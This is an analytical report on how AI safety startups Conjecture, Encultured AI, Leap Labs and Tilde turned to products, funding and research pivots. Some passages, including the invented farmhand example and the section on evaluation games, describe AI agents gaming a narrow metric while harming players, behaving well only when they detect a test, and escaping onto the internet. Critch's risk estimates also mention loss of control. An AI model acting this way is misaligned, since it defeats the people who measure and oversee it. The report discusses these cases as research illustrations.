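In a November 2022 retrospective, Conjecture (2022) wrote that most of its work had made no meaningful progress on alignment. It had found no new method that made networks more interpretable. The polytope research offered a fresh perspective, but its practical use was "negligible" because it did not yet let anyone do anything new. The post on simulators was popular and may have helped newcomers, but it had taken months, and experienced researchers who already had their own intuitions about language models did not find it useful. Refine had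 introduced its five participants to the field but had not produced the new agendas it was set up to find, so the company would not repeat it.

Conjecture counted some successes, including computing infrastructure that it thought comparable to that of many large industrial labs, but it considered this a means to alignment research, not progress in itself. Ben Pace, who commented on the forum copy that Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) posted, appreciated that they had separated producing work they liked from making progress on alignment. Few companies that depend on investors publish anything so unflattering, and the admission makes the retrospective better evidence than most of what startups write about themselves.

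Conjecture first approached the established funders of alignment research, which took far longer than it expected and used up senior staff's time. It also spent a few months shaping its research to be easy for those funders to understand, which slowed the research down. Looking back, the company thought it should have built products earlier and sought more money from venture investors. AE Studio argues for startups on the assumption that customers improve a founder's judgement. Conjecture's experience suggests that donors can also distort research when a company has to win them over before it has results.

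The company therefore hired a product team and planned a separately branded arm called Lemma Labs. The team would quickly build several demos, try them on outside testers and continue with the ones people liked. It would use the research infrastructure without taking resources from the research agenda. The plan treated product work as a source of income, but a few months later Conjecture adopted an agenda in which the product and the research were supposed to be the same thing.

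### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (February 2023) set out the new agenda. The company would build AI that reached its answers by steps resembling human reasoning, so that people could predict and limit its abilities. This was a more modest goal than alignment, which would require an AI that shares people's goals. Conjecture wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess."

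Conjecture called the opposite "Magic", meaning computation that works without anyone knowing why. By this definition, most modern machine learning and much of human intuition are Magic. Conjecture accepted that a useful system would need some Magic, but wanted to use as little as possible and to mark where it occurs. It compared this to the programming language Rust, which protects against certain memory errors by default. Programmers must label any code where that protection is off, so someone looking for the cause of a fault knows where to start.

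The systems emulate human reasoning without trying to copy the brain. A step can be a neural network or ordinary code, as long as it produces what a person's reasoning would and nothing unaccounted for happens in the background. Conjecture chose human reasoning as the model because societies know from long experience what people can and cannot do, and because laws and institutions assume those limits. Its proposed test was whether these systems could replace the people in any organisation without drastically changing how the organisation behaves. Systems that passed could then speed up research on the harder problem of aligning much more intelligent AI.

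The company conceded that this would be a slower route to powerful AI. It cited the chess programs Deep Blue, which needed a lot of specialised human work, and AlphaZero, which learned by itself and was far stronger. The approach also would not stop a malicious user. Conjecture hoped only to make it possible for careful people to avoid a disaster that would otherwise be unavoidable.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong doubted several parts of the proposal in *Cognitive Emulation*. One asked how Conjecture could claim that people know how to build safe institutions out of humans while complaining in the same post that AI companies were racing each other. Another pointed out that making a system safe for the reasons humans are safe requires first knowing those reasons. A third objection was that a system built from many simple components isn't necessarily easy to understand or correct, so this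 would have to be shown for a specific design.

Other commenters expected the plan to lose to its competitors. One wrote that researchers had tried to build intelligence from explicit reasoning steps before and had made little progress until they switched to deep learning, and that a stronger black box would probably arrive first. Another asked whether Conjecture expected users to prefer its systems anyway or was relying on lawmakers to ban the alternative. Another thought that a small organisation is most useful when it makes parts that others can adopt, such as Conjecture's interpretability tools, whereas cognitive emulation would matter only if Conjecture itself was extraordinarily successful. Someone replied that this was a good reason to try it, since most researchers avoid such bets.

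Several readers asked for a concrete research path, and one commenter said the plan sounded like "a wish to me, not like a research agenda." Conjecture had withheld most technical details because, it said, other developers were racing to build powerful systems. This may have been prudent, but it left outsiders unable to judge whether the plan could work.

### How such a system would handle an expense claim

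In July 2023, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* described libraries of small automated routines, each built for a specific task, with language models used sparingly and a person able to read and edit the steps. *Conjecture: 2 Years* (Leahy, 2024) added that the company broke tasks into primitive blocks, combined language models with ordinary software to perform each block, and assembled the blocks into longer tasks. Neither account works through an example, but an invented one shows the idea. Suppose an employee submits a photo of a hotel receipt for reimbursement.

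1. A small model, trained only to read receipts, extracts the date, the currency and each item with its price.
2. Ordinary code checks that the prices add up to the total and that the date falls within the trip. If either check fails, the claim goes to a person.
3. A second model labels each item as lodging, food, travel or "unsure". It cannot return anything else.
4. Ordinary code converts the currency and compares each item with the company's limits.
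5. An accountant sees the proposed payment together with the result of every step, and approves or changes it.

If the system rejects a legitimate breakfast expense, the accountant can open the record and see that the third step labelled it as lodging. The company can then correct that step without touching the others. A general chatbot might also process the receipt correctly and could write out its reasoning, but nobody could be sure that this reasoning had produced the answer. The system's limits are also clearer, because no step lets the label model send an email or move money.

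Leahy claimed much more than this. He wrote that the blocks worked with "perfect accuracy", and that a system given ten simple tasks would complete all ten in order, every time. He published no test results with the claim, which requires each step to be extremely reliable. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ, so ten steps that are each 99% reliable all succeed only about 90% of the time. For a chain of ten to fail less than once in a thousand runs, each step must fail less than about once in ten thousand.

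Ordinary code can reach that standard, but a model reading a crumpled receipt probably cannot. The system can avoid many errors by passing doubtful cases to a person, though each case it passes on reduces the work it saves the customer. A buyer would therefore need to know how often the system is wrong and how often it passes a case on. Conjecture published neither number. The modular design and human review are sensible engineering that others could reproduce. The near-perfect reliability remained a proposal, as did extending the method from simple office work to anything a person can think through.

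### Verbalize and the criticism of 2023

Conjecture's first known product, Verbalize, had little to do with its alignment research. Released in early 2023, it was an online speech-to-text service sold to individual consumers. The two anonymous critics, who published their review in June 2023, found it easy to use but thought it no more powerful than free models such as OpenAI's Whisper, though they knew of no detailed comparison. It also had several established competitors, including Otter and Fireflies. A few months after its release, the critics had not yet seen any commercial success. They guessed that about a third of Conjecture's staff were working on products by then, a large share for a company whose founders wanted products to pay for research.

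No later user or revenue figures have surfaced. Leahy did not mention Verbalize when he looked back in February 2024 on the company's first two years. It is unconfirmed whether Conjecture closed the product, sold it or stopped promoting it.

The critics' main complaint was about Conjecture's published research, which they thought, taken together, fell short of what an academic conference workshop would accept. They said its posts often left assumptions unstated, picked favourable evidence and did not say how confident the researchers were. They considered the simulator theory helpful but not very new, since most people working on language models were already thinking along similar lines, and they thought its bolder claims lacked a rigorous argument or an experiment to support them. They also objected that the company had grown to at least 22 people before it had a promising result, which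 they thought would make the next change of direction harder because staff become attached to their projects.

The critics also argued that if Conjecture found a product people wanted, a competitor could copy it and build it on a stronger model rented from OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to train frontier models itself, which it had promised not to do, or rent them and send revenue to the labs it considered dangerous. The critics did not think Verbalize would avoid this problem, since it had no obvious protection from competitors. They also reported that Conjecture had tried to raise its next round from investors sympathetic to AI safety, had largely failed, and had turned to ordinary venture investors as a result. This is consistent with the company's own regret about how it had raised money, although the critics did not document the round.

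Conjecture's leaders called the review a "hit piece". They said it relied on private conversations, dwelt on strategies they had abandoned and gave too much space to Leahy, attacking his character partly on the word of unnamed sources. They agreed that their research output had been weak and pointed out that they had said so publicly. To the charge that they were adding to the race between AI companies, they replied that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, with or without pressure from investors, and that anyone worried about the race should campaign to ban it. The leaders did not answer the argument about competitors and rented models.

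The critics replied that over 90% of their review rested on public information and their own impressions, and that they could hardly assess Conjecture's current strategy because the company had published so little about it. A commenter defended Conjecture, saying that after the polytope project it had switched to short research sprints, writing up preliminary findings and moving on if they were not promising. The commenter also argued that research aimed at rare large successes will look poor until one arrives. The critics accepted that promising researchers need time, but thought that $10 million and a team of twenty was a lot to support on speculation alone.

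Conjecture's early research included work by its interpretability team on sparse autoencoders, the method that Anthropic's researchers later used to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Lee Sharkey, who led that work, and several other interpretability researchers left after the company turned to cognitive emulation. The pivot may have given Conjecture something easier to explain to customers, but the company lost the people behind research that other organisations later used.

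### Enterprise customers and Tactics

By February 2024 Leahy was describing cognitive emulation as "the AI businesses actually want to buy." He argued that businesses want a system that carries out instructions exactly, and would give up some of GPT-4's skill at poetry to get it. He said the company, by then twenty people, was already working with its first enterprise customers and wanted a few more. He did not name the customers or say what they had bought, and none has confirmed his claim. His argument about what businesses want is plausible, particularly for regulated businesses that have to explain their decisions. It also narrowed the company's aim. Leahy now presented the work as a solution to control, meaning that an AI does what it is told and nothing more, and wrote that nobody had a solution to alignment.

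Conjecture's next product was Tactics, a programming tool for building automations out of steps that a developer can inspect. On an undated product page, the company calls it the foundation of cognitive emulation and invites new partners. Its intended users appear to be software developers and their employers, a change from the consumers who might have bought Verbalize.

*Conjecture: A Roadmap for Cognitive Software* (Leahy and Alfour, December 2024) explained the reasoning behind such a tool. Leahy and Alfour wanted to automate any task a manager could describe on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. They argued that programmers can test a conventional program piece by piece but cannot take out part of a neural network and test it alone. Developers who improve a model's score on one test often lower its score on another, and cannot predict when this will happen. The founders also cared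 about who is responsible for mistakes. If a line of code made a social network demote posts by an ethnic minority, a court could find the line and the people who approved it, but if a neural network had the same effect, the company could blame the algorithm.

Splitting a task into steps helps with both problems, but only down to the level of the individual step. Developers can test the model that reads receipts on thousands of receipts, which is far easier than testing a general chatbot on everything people might ask. But the model is still a neural network, so they cannot see how it works. Interpretability research could help with that, but Conjecture had moved away from it.

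The published examples of Tactics in use are modest. In December 2024 Conjecture posted tutorials for a text-based game and for a copy of Infinite Craft, a browser game in which players combine words to make new ones. The tutorials show that developers could build working programs with Tactics, but they provide little evidence of its reliability, because an odd answer in a word game does no harm. It is unconfirmed how many developers or businesses used Tactics, or whether anyone paid for it.

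### Present state

In July 2026, Conjecture's website listed no research article newer than December 2024, and no dated source from 2025 or 2026 confirms that the company is trading. It may still be operating, since it always kept much of its work private and a business with a few corporate clients has little need to publish. Tactics is its latest known product, but it may have released others since.

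Conjecture's chances of having survived depend partly on how much it raised, which is disputed. Twenty employees at $150,000 each would cost $3 million a year before any spending on computers. If Conjecture raised $10 million in 2022, that money would have run out around the middle of 2025. With $25 million, it could have lasted until about 2030. Revenue, later investment or a smaller staff would make either date later.

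The founders also became more involved in politics. They initially doubted that AI developers could be persuaded to coordinate, but by November 2022 they had changed their minds and were working on it directly. The critics of 2023 reported that Leahy spent a lot of effort on British policymakers, and his list of the company's achievements in 2024 included advising politicians and hosting an international conference in Japan. In their roadmap that December, Leahy and Alfour attacked the technology companies that had helped defeat SB-1047, a Californian bill to make developers liable for AI disasters causing more than $500 million of damage. Campaigning could also help the business, because limits on powerful general models would remove the competitors that cognitive emulation was least able to match. How the founders have divided their time between the company and policy work since then is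 unconfirmed.

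## Encultured AI and Leap Labs: from alignment research to medicine and science

Conjecture changed products several times but kept selling software, while Encultured AI and Leap Labs moved into other industries. Encultured AI planned a video game in which researchers could test AI systems, and later offered to help patients research their illnesses. Leap Labs set out to explain what any AI model had learned, then began using such explanations to look for discoveries in scientific data.

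### A game that would double as a test

Andrew Critch and Nick Hay founded Encultured AI in California. Critch's role there began in December 2021, according to The Org's directory entry *Andrew Critch*. He is a mathematician who had worked on open-source game theory, the study of how programs should treat one another when they can read each other's code. LessWrong's wiki entry *Encultured AI (org)* calls the company a public benefit corporation.

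In its first planning post, Encultured AI described a platform for experiments on safety and alignment, made up of environments, tasks and tools for building more of both. The public would use the platform through consumer products. Critch and Hay (2022) revealed in *Announcing Encultured AI* that the product would be a video game. They thought that a world where many people had fun in different ways would be a good place to test AI systems. An experimental AI might wreck what players had built, or subtly change the game's culture in a way they disliked. They reasoned that an AI that spoiled the fun probably shouldn't act on its own in the real world. Later, the company hoped to challenge the top AI labs to make their systems play "in a way that humans end up endorsing."

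Such a game could show effects of an AI system that an ordinary test would miss. Suppose the game has two hundred villages of about twenty players each, and researchers put an AI farmhand in a randomly chosen half of them, with instructions to increase the harvest. Suppose the harvest in those villages then rises by 30%, but 24% of their players quit within a month, compared with 8% elsewhere, because the farmhand has been digging up their flower gardens to plant wheat. The farmhand would succeed on a test that measured only wheat. Researchers could then add a second farmhand from another developer and see whether the two share the village stream or fight over it.

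A bad result in the game would be more informative than a good one, because an AI that behaves well in the game may be doing so only because it can tell that it is in a game, or may behave differently when more is at stake. Critch and Hay claimed only that a failure would count against releasing a system.

The game was meant to fund itself, because players would pay for the fun even if they didn't care about alignment. A larger and more varied group of players would also make for a better test, so Critch and Hay expected the pressure to win customers to support their long-term goals. Their plan neatly answers Kat Woods's worry that customers pull a safety company away from its purpose.

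An AI can be fun to play with without being aligned, though. Many popular games appeal to players because they involve robbery and betrayal, and players might love an AI that was good at both. Critch and Hay saw part of this problem and set rules for their own company, but rival studios would not have to follow them. If players demanded some violence, the company might allow it, but only alongside features that rewarded people for avoiding it. Critch and Hay also promised to keep the game free of characters capable of suffering, and to prevent self-improving AI agents from forming inside it and escaping onto the internet, though they thought this extremely unlikely with the technology of the time.

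One reader of the announcement asked why the company didn't put its AI into Minecraft or Terraria, which already had players and were easy to modify. A new game could fail because too few people liked it, even if the AI worked well. Another reader shared the concern but was somewhat reassured that the company had hired Brandon Reinhart, who had spent twelve years at the games company Valve working on *Team Fortress 2* and *Dota 2*. A third warned that researchers training agents in three-dimensional worlds were still setting them much easier goals, such as navigating a maze or finding an object.

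It is unconfirmed whether Encultured AI ever released a playable version of its game. Two years after the company's announcement, a LessWrong reader asked Critch about its change of direction. Softmax later built its own game environments for AI agents, after Encultured AI had dropped its plan for them.

### Who paid for it

Another early reader asked who Encultured AI's investors and directors were, and what would make the company choose well when profit conflicted with its mission. The investors are still unclear. VCBacked's *Encultured AI* (2023), a funding database entry, lists $4.1 million raised in total, with the latest round in March 2023. No first-hand source confirms the amount or the date. The entry calls that round a Series A, which usually follows a seed round, but does not establish that a venture fund took part.

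If the figure is right, it would have been enough to pay eight people $150,000 a year each for about three years and five months, until the middle of 2026. Most of them would have had to work on building a game from scratch, and large commercial games take far bigger teams years to make.

Critch also has close ties to philanthropic funders. He volunteers for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes donations to projects concerned with humanity's long-term future. By 2024 it was also making grants to for-profit companies without taking shares in return. Critch refers to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, as "my cofounder", but does not say of which organisation. It is unconfirmed whether Tallinn or the fund gave Encultured AI any money.

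### Critch's case for healthcare

Critch (2024) explained the move in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He expected someone to develop AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at least comparable to a person's, before the end of 2029, and he gave humanity about a 15% chance of surviving its arrival. He saw a 35% chance that people would fatally lose control of one of the first AGI systems, and a 50% chance that they would keep control at first but die out after gradually handing the economy over to machines.

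He calls this slower process industrial dehumanization. Companies automate one industry after another until machines can mine, manufacture, transport and generate power for each other without human workers or customers. Pollution, exhausted resources or war then kills the remaining people, probably between 2040 and 2050. Making AI obedient would not prevent this, because some people would order obedient machines to carry on. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch estimates that 1% to 10% of AI developers accept the replacement of humanity. This is a personal impression, not a survey result, and much of the 50% figure depends on it.

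His remedy is to make sure that industries serving people stay rich and influential. Hospitals and clinics have a commercial interest in laws that keep people alive and well, so a healthcare industry that gained a lot from AI would have the money and the motive to defend those laws. Critch compares this to regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulators to favour it, except that the special interest would be the human species. He also argues that products change minds faster than reports do, and that the release of ChatGPT with GPT-4 did far more to make people take advanced AI seriously than all the earlier policy papers.

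A reader asked how people could keep such influence over regulators after losing the economic, political or military power behind it. Critch answered that they could not, so they must keep some of that power. He restated the goal without explaining how a healthcare company would help reach it. Other readers thought the balance between industries was too abstract to plan around, and predicted that working out the details would reveal a flaw. One of them suggested that the people who hold most of the world's power already oppose human extinction, so using AI to convince them that extinction is coming might help more.

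### A new route or a new aim

Critch describes healthcare as the latest step in one line of work. In about 2016, he concluded that the dangers of many AI systems interacting were more neglected than the danger of a single one. He approached them first through game theory, then through video games "tailored to include caretaking relationships", and then through the real economy. His broad aim throughout was for people to survive in a world full of powerful AI systems.

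The company's role in this changed much more. A lab was supposed to learn from the game if its system made people miserable, and then fix the system. A healthcare company would instead add to the industry's economic weight, and it could do everything Critch hopes for without anyone learning how to align an AI. American healthcare already takes in trillions of dollars a year, so a small firm adds almost nothing to that weight unless others copy it.

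The argument about industries also doesn't explain why the company left games, because Critch's list of industries that serve people and not machines includes entertainment, and a successful game studio would have counted. He prefers healthcare partly because health means something similar at every scale. He suggests that cells, people, companies and countries are all healthy when they can sustain themselves, live in harmony with others and keep boundaries that are flexible but still work. When Encultured AI turned to healthcare, it made this idea its long-term goal, under the name "artificial general healthcare". It speculated that the theory needed to treat auto-immune disorders, in which the body attacks itself, might not be so different from the theory needed to repair a society. Work on that theory would have continued the company's earlier research on cooperation.

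The service Critch describes doesn't need such a theory. Patients hire the company to gather their medical records, research a question about their health, and prepare good questions for a doctor's appointment. Staff do this with AI tools they build as they go. They don't train AI on sensitive patient data, and patients can have their data deleted. These protections are sensible, but they limit what researchers could learn from the work.

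Critch continued to work outside the company on controlling AI for a day or a day and a half each week, through the University of California, Berkeley, and as a volunteer. He also wrote that he would find it rewarding to help people with their health even if humanity did not survive. Although healthcare is a new way for Critch to pursue his old aim, it is closer to a new aim for Encultured AI, which no longer depends on the experiments it set out to make possible.

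### Patients, clinicians and a chat service

Encultured AI now does business as HealthcareAgents, where The Org dates Critch's role to January 2024. On an undated sign-up page titled *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare*, the company offers patient advocacy and support for clinicians, mostly in the United States. The page lists several other names the company was trying out in advertisements, including BayesMed, CureWith and HealWith, so it was evidently still testing what would attract customers. The number of customers it found and the amount they paid are unconfirmed.

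Critch also runs theMultiplicity.ai, which has no particular connection to medicine. Users type a question once and get answers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models, with a summary of where the models agree and disagree. *theMultiplicity.ai*, a listing on the software marketplace G2, gives a starting price of $5 a month. Comparing models can expose a mistake that only one of them makes, but models trained on similar text may all make the same mistake. The service also depends on the frontier labs for its answers, a kind of dependence that Conjecture's critics had warned about.

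Public descriptions of Encultured AI are out of date. The LessWrong wiki entry, last updated on 30 December 2024, still described the platform for alignment experiments as the company's main strategy, almost a year after the healthcare business began. The funding database still lists it as a video game company. Critch's own pages describe HealthcareAgents as an operating business, but no dated source from 2026 confirms that it has paying clients.

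### Leap Labs and the universal engine

Jessica Rumbelow came to interpretability through medicine. In 2019 she was building AI systems for pathology, the study of diseased tissue, and wondered what they had learned. Leap Labs says it grew out of her discovery that her models had sometimes learned things she did not know. She later attracted wide attention with research on glitch tokens, odd fragments of text that make a language model behave erratically. She founded the company with Jugal Patel, who had worked in finance and operations.

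When Leap Labs introduced itself in 2023, it announced "a universal interpretability engine". A user would give the engine a model, ideally with its training data, and get back a readable explanation of what the model had learned. The company wanted its methods to assume as little as possible about a model's design or the type of data, so that they would still work on the next year's models. The methods also had to give the same answer whatever random numbers they started from.

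One standard method of this kind generates the input that a model scores as most typical of a class. For example, a model might sort photographs of leaves into healthy and diseased with 97% accuracy. A researcher could use this method to find out which features the model uses to classify a leaf as diseased.

1. Start with an image of random noise and run it through the model, recording the score for "diseased".
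2. Calculate for each pixel whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise that score.
3. Change every pixel a little in the direction that helps.
4. Run the new image through the model, and repeat the process several hundred times.

This method adjusts the image while keeping the model fixed, the reverse of training. Suppose the final image has brown spots, as expected, but also a strip of ruler along its lower edge. The researcher checks the training photographs and finds that whoever photographed the diseased leaves laid a ruler beside them to measure the spots. The model has partly learned to detect rulers, and would do worse in a field. Measuring its accuracy on similar photographs could not have revealed this. The agents in CoinRun had a similar problem.

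In practice, an image that maximises the score alone often looks like static, because networks can respond strongly to faint patterns that mean nothing to people. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for unrealistic images and look for the x that maximises

f(x) − λR(x)

where f(x) is the model's score for the class, R(x) measures how unrealistic the image is, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a very simple model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x, and R(x) can be the sum of their squares. The best image is then w/2λ. Every starting point leads to it, and a different λ only makes the same picture stronger or fainter.

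A deep network is less convenient because its score can have many separate peaks. Two random starts may end in two different images, and changing λ can change what the image shows. A researcher who suspects rulers could keep adjusting λ until one appears. In its introduction, Leap warned against tweaking a method until its output looks sensible, and required a theoretical reason for every such setting. It gave no results there to show that the engine met this demanding standard.

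### Who would have bought the engine

Leap wanted every leading AI lab to use its system eventually. It also expected governments and companies to start auditing powerful models, at least for bias, and hoped to supply the methods. Meanwhile, it planned to publicly attack powerful models to show how fragile they were and encourage caution. A lab might hesitate to buy from a company that was publicly embarrassing it. And if a method needs access to a model's inner workings, an outside company can't use it on a closed model unless the owner cooperates.

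In its introduction on the Alignment Forum, Leap Labs called science "an important side quest". The company wanted to slow down powerful general systems while speeding up narrow ones that could help researchers. The scientific aim confused one commenter, who had assumed it was directly about preventing catastrophe from AI. After an exchange, the commenter accepted that it could be useful and was not worried about narrow scientific systems themselves, but thought the methods behind them might carry some risk.

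Scientific discovery began as a side project for Leap Labs and later became its business. An undated job advertisement describes Leap Labs as a young company that uses deep learning and interpretability "to accelerate scientific discovery from data". The team also released PIZZA, a tool for tracing a language model's answer back to parts of the prompt, but introduced itself in the accompanying post as a company working on scientific discovery. In another post, Rumbelow wrote that she cared less about chatbots than about better medicine and much longer lives.

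Leap's change of direction was smaller than Encultured AI's in one respect, because its new product still depends on the research the company was founded to do. But the purpose of examining a model has changed from finding flaws for safety researchers to fix, such as the ruler, to helping scientists learn something real about leaves that the model may have detected.

### How the Discovery Engine looks for hypotheses

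Leap's system trains a model on a dataset, uses interpretability methods to extract the patterns the model relies on, and offers them to researchers as hypotheses. *The Discovery Engine*, by Leap's own researchers, describes the system as suitable for any field and aimed at complex relationships that people might not think to look for.

In a hypothetical trial that illustrates this kind of pattern, researchers grow wheat on 400 plots, with or without extra nitrogen and with either a little water or a lot.

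| | Little water | Plenty of water | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra nitrogen | 5 tonnes per hectare | 6 tonnes per hectare | 5.5 tonnes per hectare |
| Extra nitrogen | 4 tonnes per hectare | 7 tonnes per hectare | 5.5 tonnes per hectare |

Nitrogen increases the harvest by a tonne on wet plots and reduces it by a tonne on dry ones, so anyone who compares only the averages will conclude that it makes no difference. A neural network trained to predict the harvest from all the measurements can learn this interaction without anyone suggesting it, and the engine's interpretability methods then have to extract it from the network.

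A person could easily check nitrogen and water together, but with 40 measurements there are 780 possible pairs and many more groups of three. Searching them all automatically would save a lot of time, and Leap claims that its engine is hundreds of times faster than manual analysis. It also says that the engine needs only hundreds of samples rather than hundreds of thousands, which would matter a great deal in fields where each sample is a season's crop or a newly made alloy.

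Searching this broadly also produces false leads. If none of the 780 pairs had a real effect and each had a 5% chance of looking important by accident, about 39 would look important. Testing those 39 on data the search hadn't used would leave about two. But a researcher with only a few hundred samples has little data to set aside for this test, and a flexible model fits chance patterns more easily in a small dataset. A scientist would need to know how many of the engine's suggestions pass this test, as well as how well the underlying model predicts.

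Leap also claims that its approach explores the possible insights "free of bias and assumptions". The engine may avoid a scientist's bias towards a favourite theory, but someone still chose what to measure and which plots to include. If farmers rather than researchers had decided where to use the nitrogen, they might have put it on their best soil. The engine would then find that nitrogen was associated with good harvests, but could not determine from that data alone whether the nitrogen or the soil was responsible.

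Rediscovering a known result is a useful first test. If the engine found the link between nitrogen and water in old data without being told about it, then it can recover a real pattern. However, a competent statistician might have found the same link, and the developers may have known what they were hoping to see. A new finding is worth more to a customer, but it remains a hypothesis until someone runs the trial. Leap's claims about speed and sample size concern how efficiently the engine produces such hypotheses. It is unclear how many have been confirmed by outside laboratories.

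### Leap's money and customers

Leap's documented funding is philanthropic. The grant summary *Jessica Rumbelow* records seed funding to start an interpretability organisation whose commercial products would support long-term research. *Leap Labs Interpretability Research*, an undated notice from Open Philanthropy, one of the largest donors to AI safety, records a $230,000 grant, made mainly on the advice of an outside technical expert. That would pay three people $100,000 a year each for about nine months. Leap also sought investors from its first announcement, but the amount it raised from them is unconfirmed.

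Both donors funded interpretability because of the risks of advanced AI. Neither grant shows that they would have paid for crop science, although the first donor anticipated that the company would need to sell something.

Leap chose agricultural biology and materials science as its first markets, according to an undated profile by the AI Conference. The pharmaceutical industry is harder for a newcomer to enter, and Leap saw agriculture as a way into it because the two fields have similar data and large companies such as Bayer have both crop and drug divisions. In materials science, it planned to start with energy. The profile does not describe Bayer as a customer, and Leap's customers are unconfirmed, as is its state in 2026. Goodfire, another interpretability company, has also worked with scientific partners.

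## Tilde: interpretability as a way to build better models

Tilde, a Californian company also known as Tilde Research, examines models to improve them, whereas Leap Labs does so to learn about crops and alloys. Tilde has long named both better performance and safety as aims, so it is a useful case for studying whether interpretability companies drift towards making AI more capable.

Simplify's jobs-site profile, *Tilde Research*, lists the company as founded in 2024 and based in Palo Alto. Startups.fm's *Tilde* gives 2020, but no other source supports that date. The founders' identities are unconfirmed. Adam Karvonen, Dhruv Pai, Mason Wang and Ben Keigwin wrote the company's best-known early work, published in December 2024. Built In's *Tilde* lists ten employees.

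### Reading and steering a model in use

Tilde first offered tools for models that customers had already deployed. Simplify describes "interpreter models", which help people see what another model is doing, and controls over which internal features influence its output. Both work while the model is generating a reply, so the customer does not have to retrain it. Guide Labs, by contrast, builds a new model designed to be readable.

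Suppose an insurer's chatbot keeps promising to pay claims that nobody has reviewed. An engineer could look for a feature that is active when the chatbot makes promises, and weaken it whenever it appears. If the insurer rents a closed model, the engineer can't reach its activations and can only change the prompt or filter the replies.

### Benchify's unwanted patterns

Tilde tested the idea on a problem at Benchify, a software-testing firm that used language models to write fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a program many generated inputs and checks that every result follows some rule. A fuzz test for a function that tidies American phone numbers might try thousands of messy numbers and check that each result has ten digits.

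Models often write such checks with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe what text should look like. If the pattern is slightly wrong, the test reports a fault in a program that works. Benchify noticed that its model was much more likely to avoid these false alarms when it used ordinary text operations, such as counting digits, though the tests might then cover less. Benchify therefore wanted the model to stop using regular expressions.

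Asking the model to stop did not work. Benchify's instructions were already long, and when it changed them to deal with regular expressions, the model began to break other rules. Benchify also tried having a second model rewrite the answers, but gave that up too.

Tilde used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's mixed activity into features that people can try to name. According to the model card for Tilde Research's *sieve_coding*, the team trained them on a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions, using activations from layers 8, 10 and 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. These autoencoders keep only the k most active features for each token and set the rest to zero, with k at 64 in one setting and 512 in another. Training took about nine hours on an A100, a data-centre processor, which would cost less than $20 at $2 an hour.

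Nobody had to label regular expressions for this training. Afterwards, the researchers picked out features that were active when the model was using one, and those features became both a detector and a control. The program calculated the chosen features' activity as the model wrote, and changed the model's activations only if a feature was active. In one version, it removed the part of the activations that pointed in the feature's direction:

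z′ = z − (z · d)d if the feature is active, and z′ = z if it is not

Here z is the list of activations for one token and d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. If z were (3, 4) and d were (1, 0), the new list would be (0, 4). When the model was writing something else, the feature stayed inactive and the program did not change the activations.

The main comparison was with supervised probes. To build one, researchers collect examples with and without the behaviour and find the direction in the activations that best separates them. They can then use that direction to detect the behaviour or steer the model, as Tilde did with its features. Karvonen and colleagues' post, *Sieve: SAEs Beat Baselines on a Real-World Task*, concluded that the autoencoder features beat these baselines.

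### How much the result proves

In his Shortform on the Alignment Forum, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks wrote that if the result held up, it was the first known use of sparse autoencoders on a problem found in practice. Earlier demonstrations had mostly used tasks that researchers chose themselves. He gave two explanations for the result: data that isolated the use of regular expressions was hard to collect, which weakened the probes, and steering with features had fewer side effects than the alternatives.

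Marks was not fully convinced by either. He had often argued that interpretability would be most useful where something about a task prevents people from collecting good labelled data, but he thought collecting examples of regular expressions was only "tricky and annoying". He guessed that someone skilled at generating artificial data could train probes that beat the features, and he thought there was about a 30% chance that the researchers had just been unlucky with their data.

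He found the second explanation more surprising, because steering with features often has unintended effects, while a written instruction can be very specific. Another researcher answered that Tilde's intervention acts only when the feature is active, whereas an instruction is present in every prompt. The steering therefore depends on how accurately the feature detects its target. If the feature also responded to harmless text operations, the program would disrupt code that Benchify wanted.

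Readers also asked about a much simpler remedy called rejection sampling, in which the customer discards any test that contains a regular expression and asks the model for another. One of them worked out when this becomes expensive. If an answer breaks a rule with probability p, and there are n independent rules, the average number of attempts needed is

1 / (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model breaks one rule 10% of the time, the customer needs an average of 1.11 attempts to get an output that follows it. Steering that reduced the failures to 1% would lower that to 1.01. With twenty such rules, steering would cut the average from 8.2 attempts to 1.2, but Benchify was having trouble with only one rule.

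The team replied that it had not considered rejection sampling and suspected it would perform well. This is a serious gap, because the study's main claim is that its method beat the baselines. Arthur Conmy, another interpretability researcher, had suggested a variant that needs less compute, which is to check the code every hundred tokens or so and, if a regular expression has appeared, go back, insert a comment telling the model not to use one, and continue. Pai thought this was a reasonable baseline but said that the resampling would take a lot of compute and that it would be hard to write a useful comment. A reader disputed the point about compute, since the computer can save and reuse its earlier calculations.

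*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published the following month, tested steering more broadly and found that even simple methods outperformed sparse autoencoders. Prompting worked especially well. Tilde's result is consistent with this, because Benchify came to Tilde's attention as a case where prompting had already failed, but *AXBENCH* suggests that such cases are uncommon. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reported that attempts to use feature maps for practical work had generally failed to beat simpler methods. Different teams had also produced different maps of the same model, which is a problem for anyone who wants to sell a map as an explanation.

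### One customer's problem and a market

Benchify had a real problem, but it did not put Tilde's solution into production. The team said Benchify was working on parts of its software unrelated to machine learning. Tilde had also built the demonstration on a standard research library that runs models too slowly for most commercial services, so an engineer would have had to rebuild it on faster software. There is no record that Benchify paid.

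The study also did not show how often Tilde could repeat the job. Tilde Research advises against using these autoencoders for general purposes because it trained them on very specific data. Training new ones would be cheap, but finding the right features, testing them and installing them in a customer's system takes specialists. If two engineers earning $200,000 a year each needed three weeks, the labour would cost about $23,000. The customer might get most of the benefit from a filter that its own programmers could write in an afternoon.

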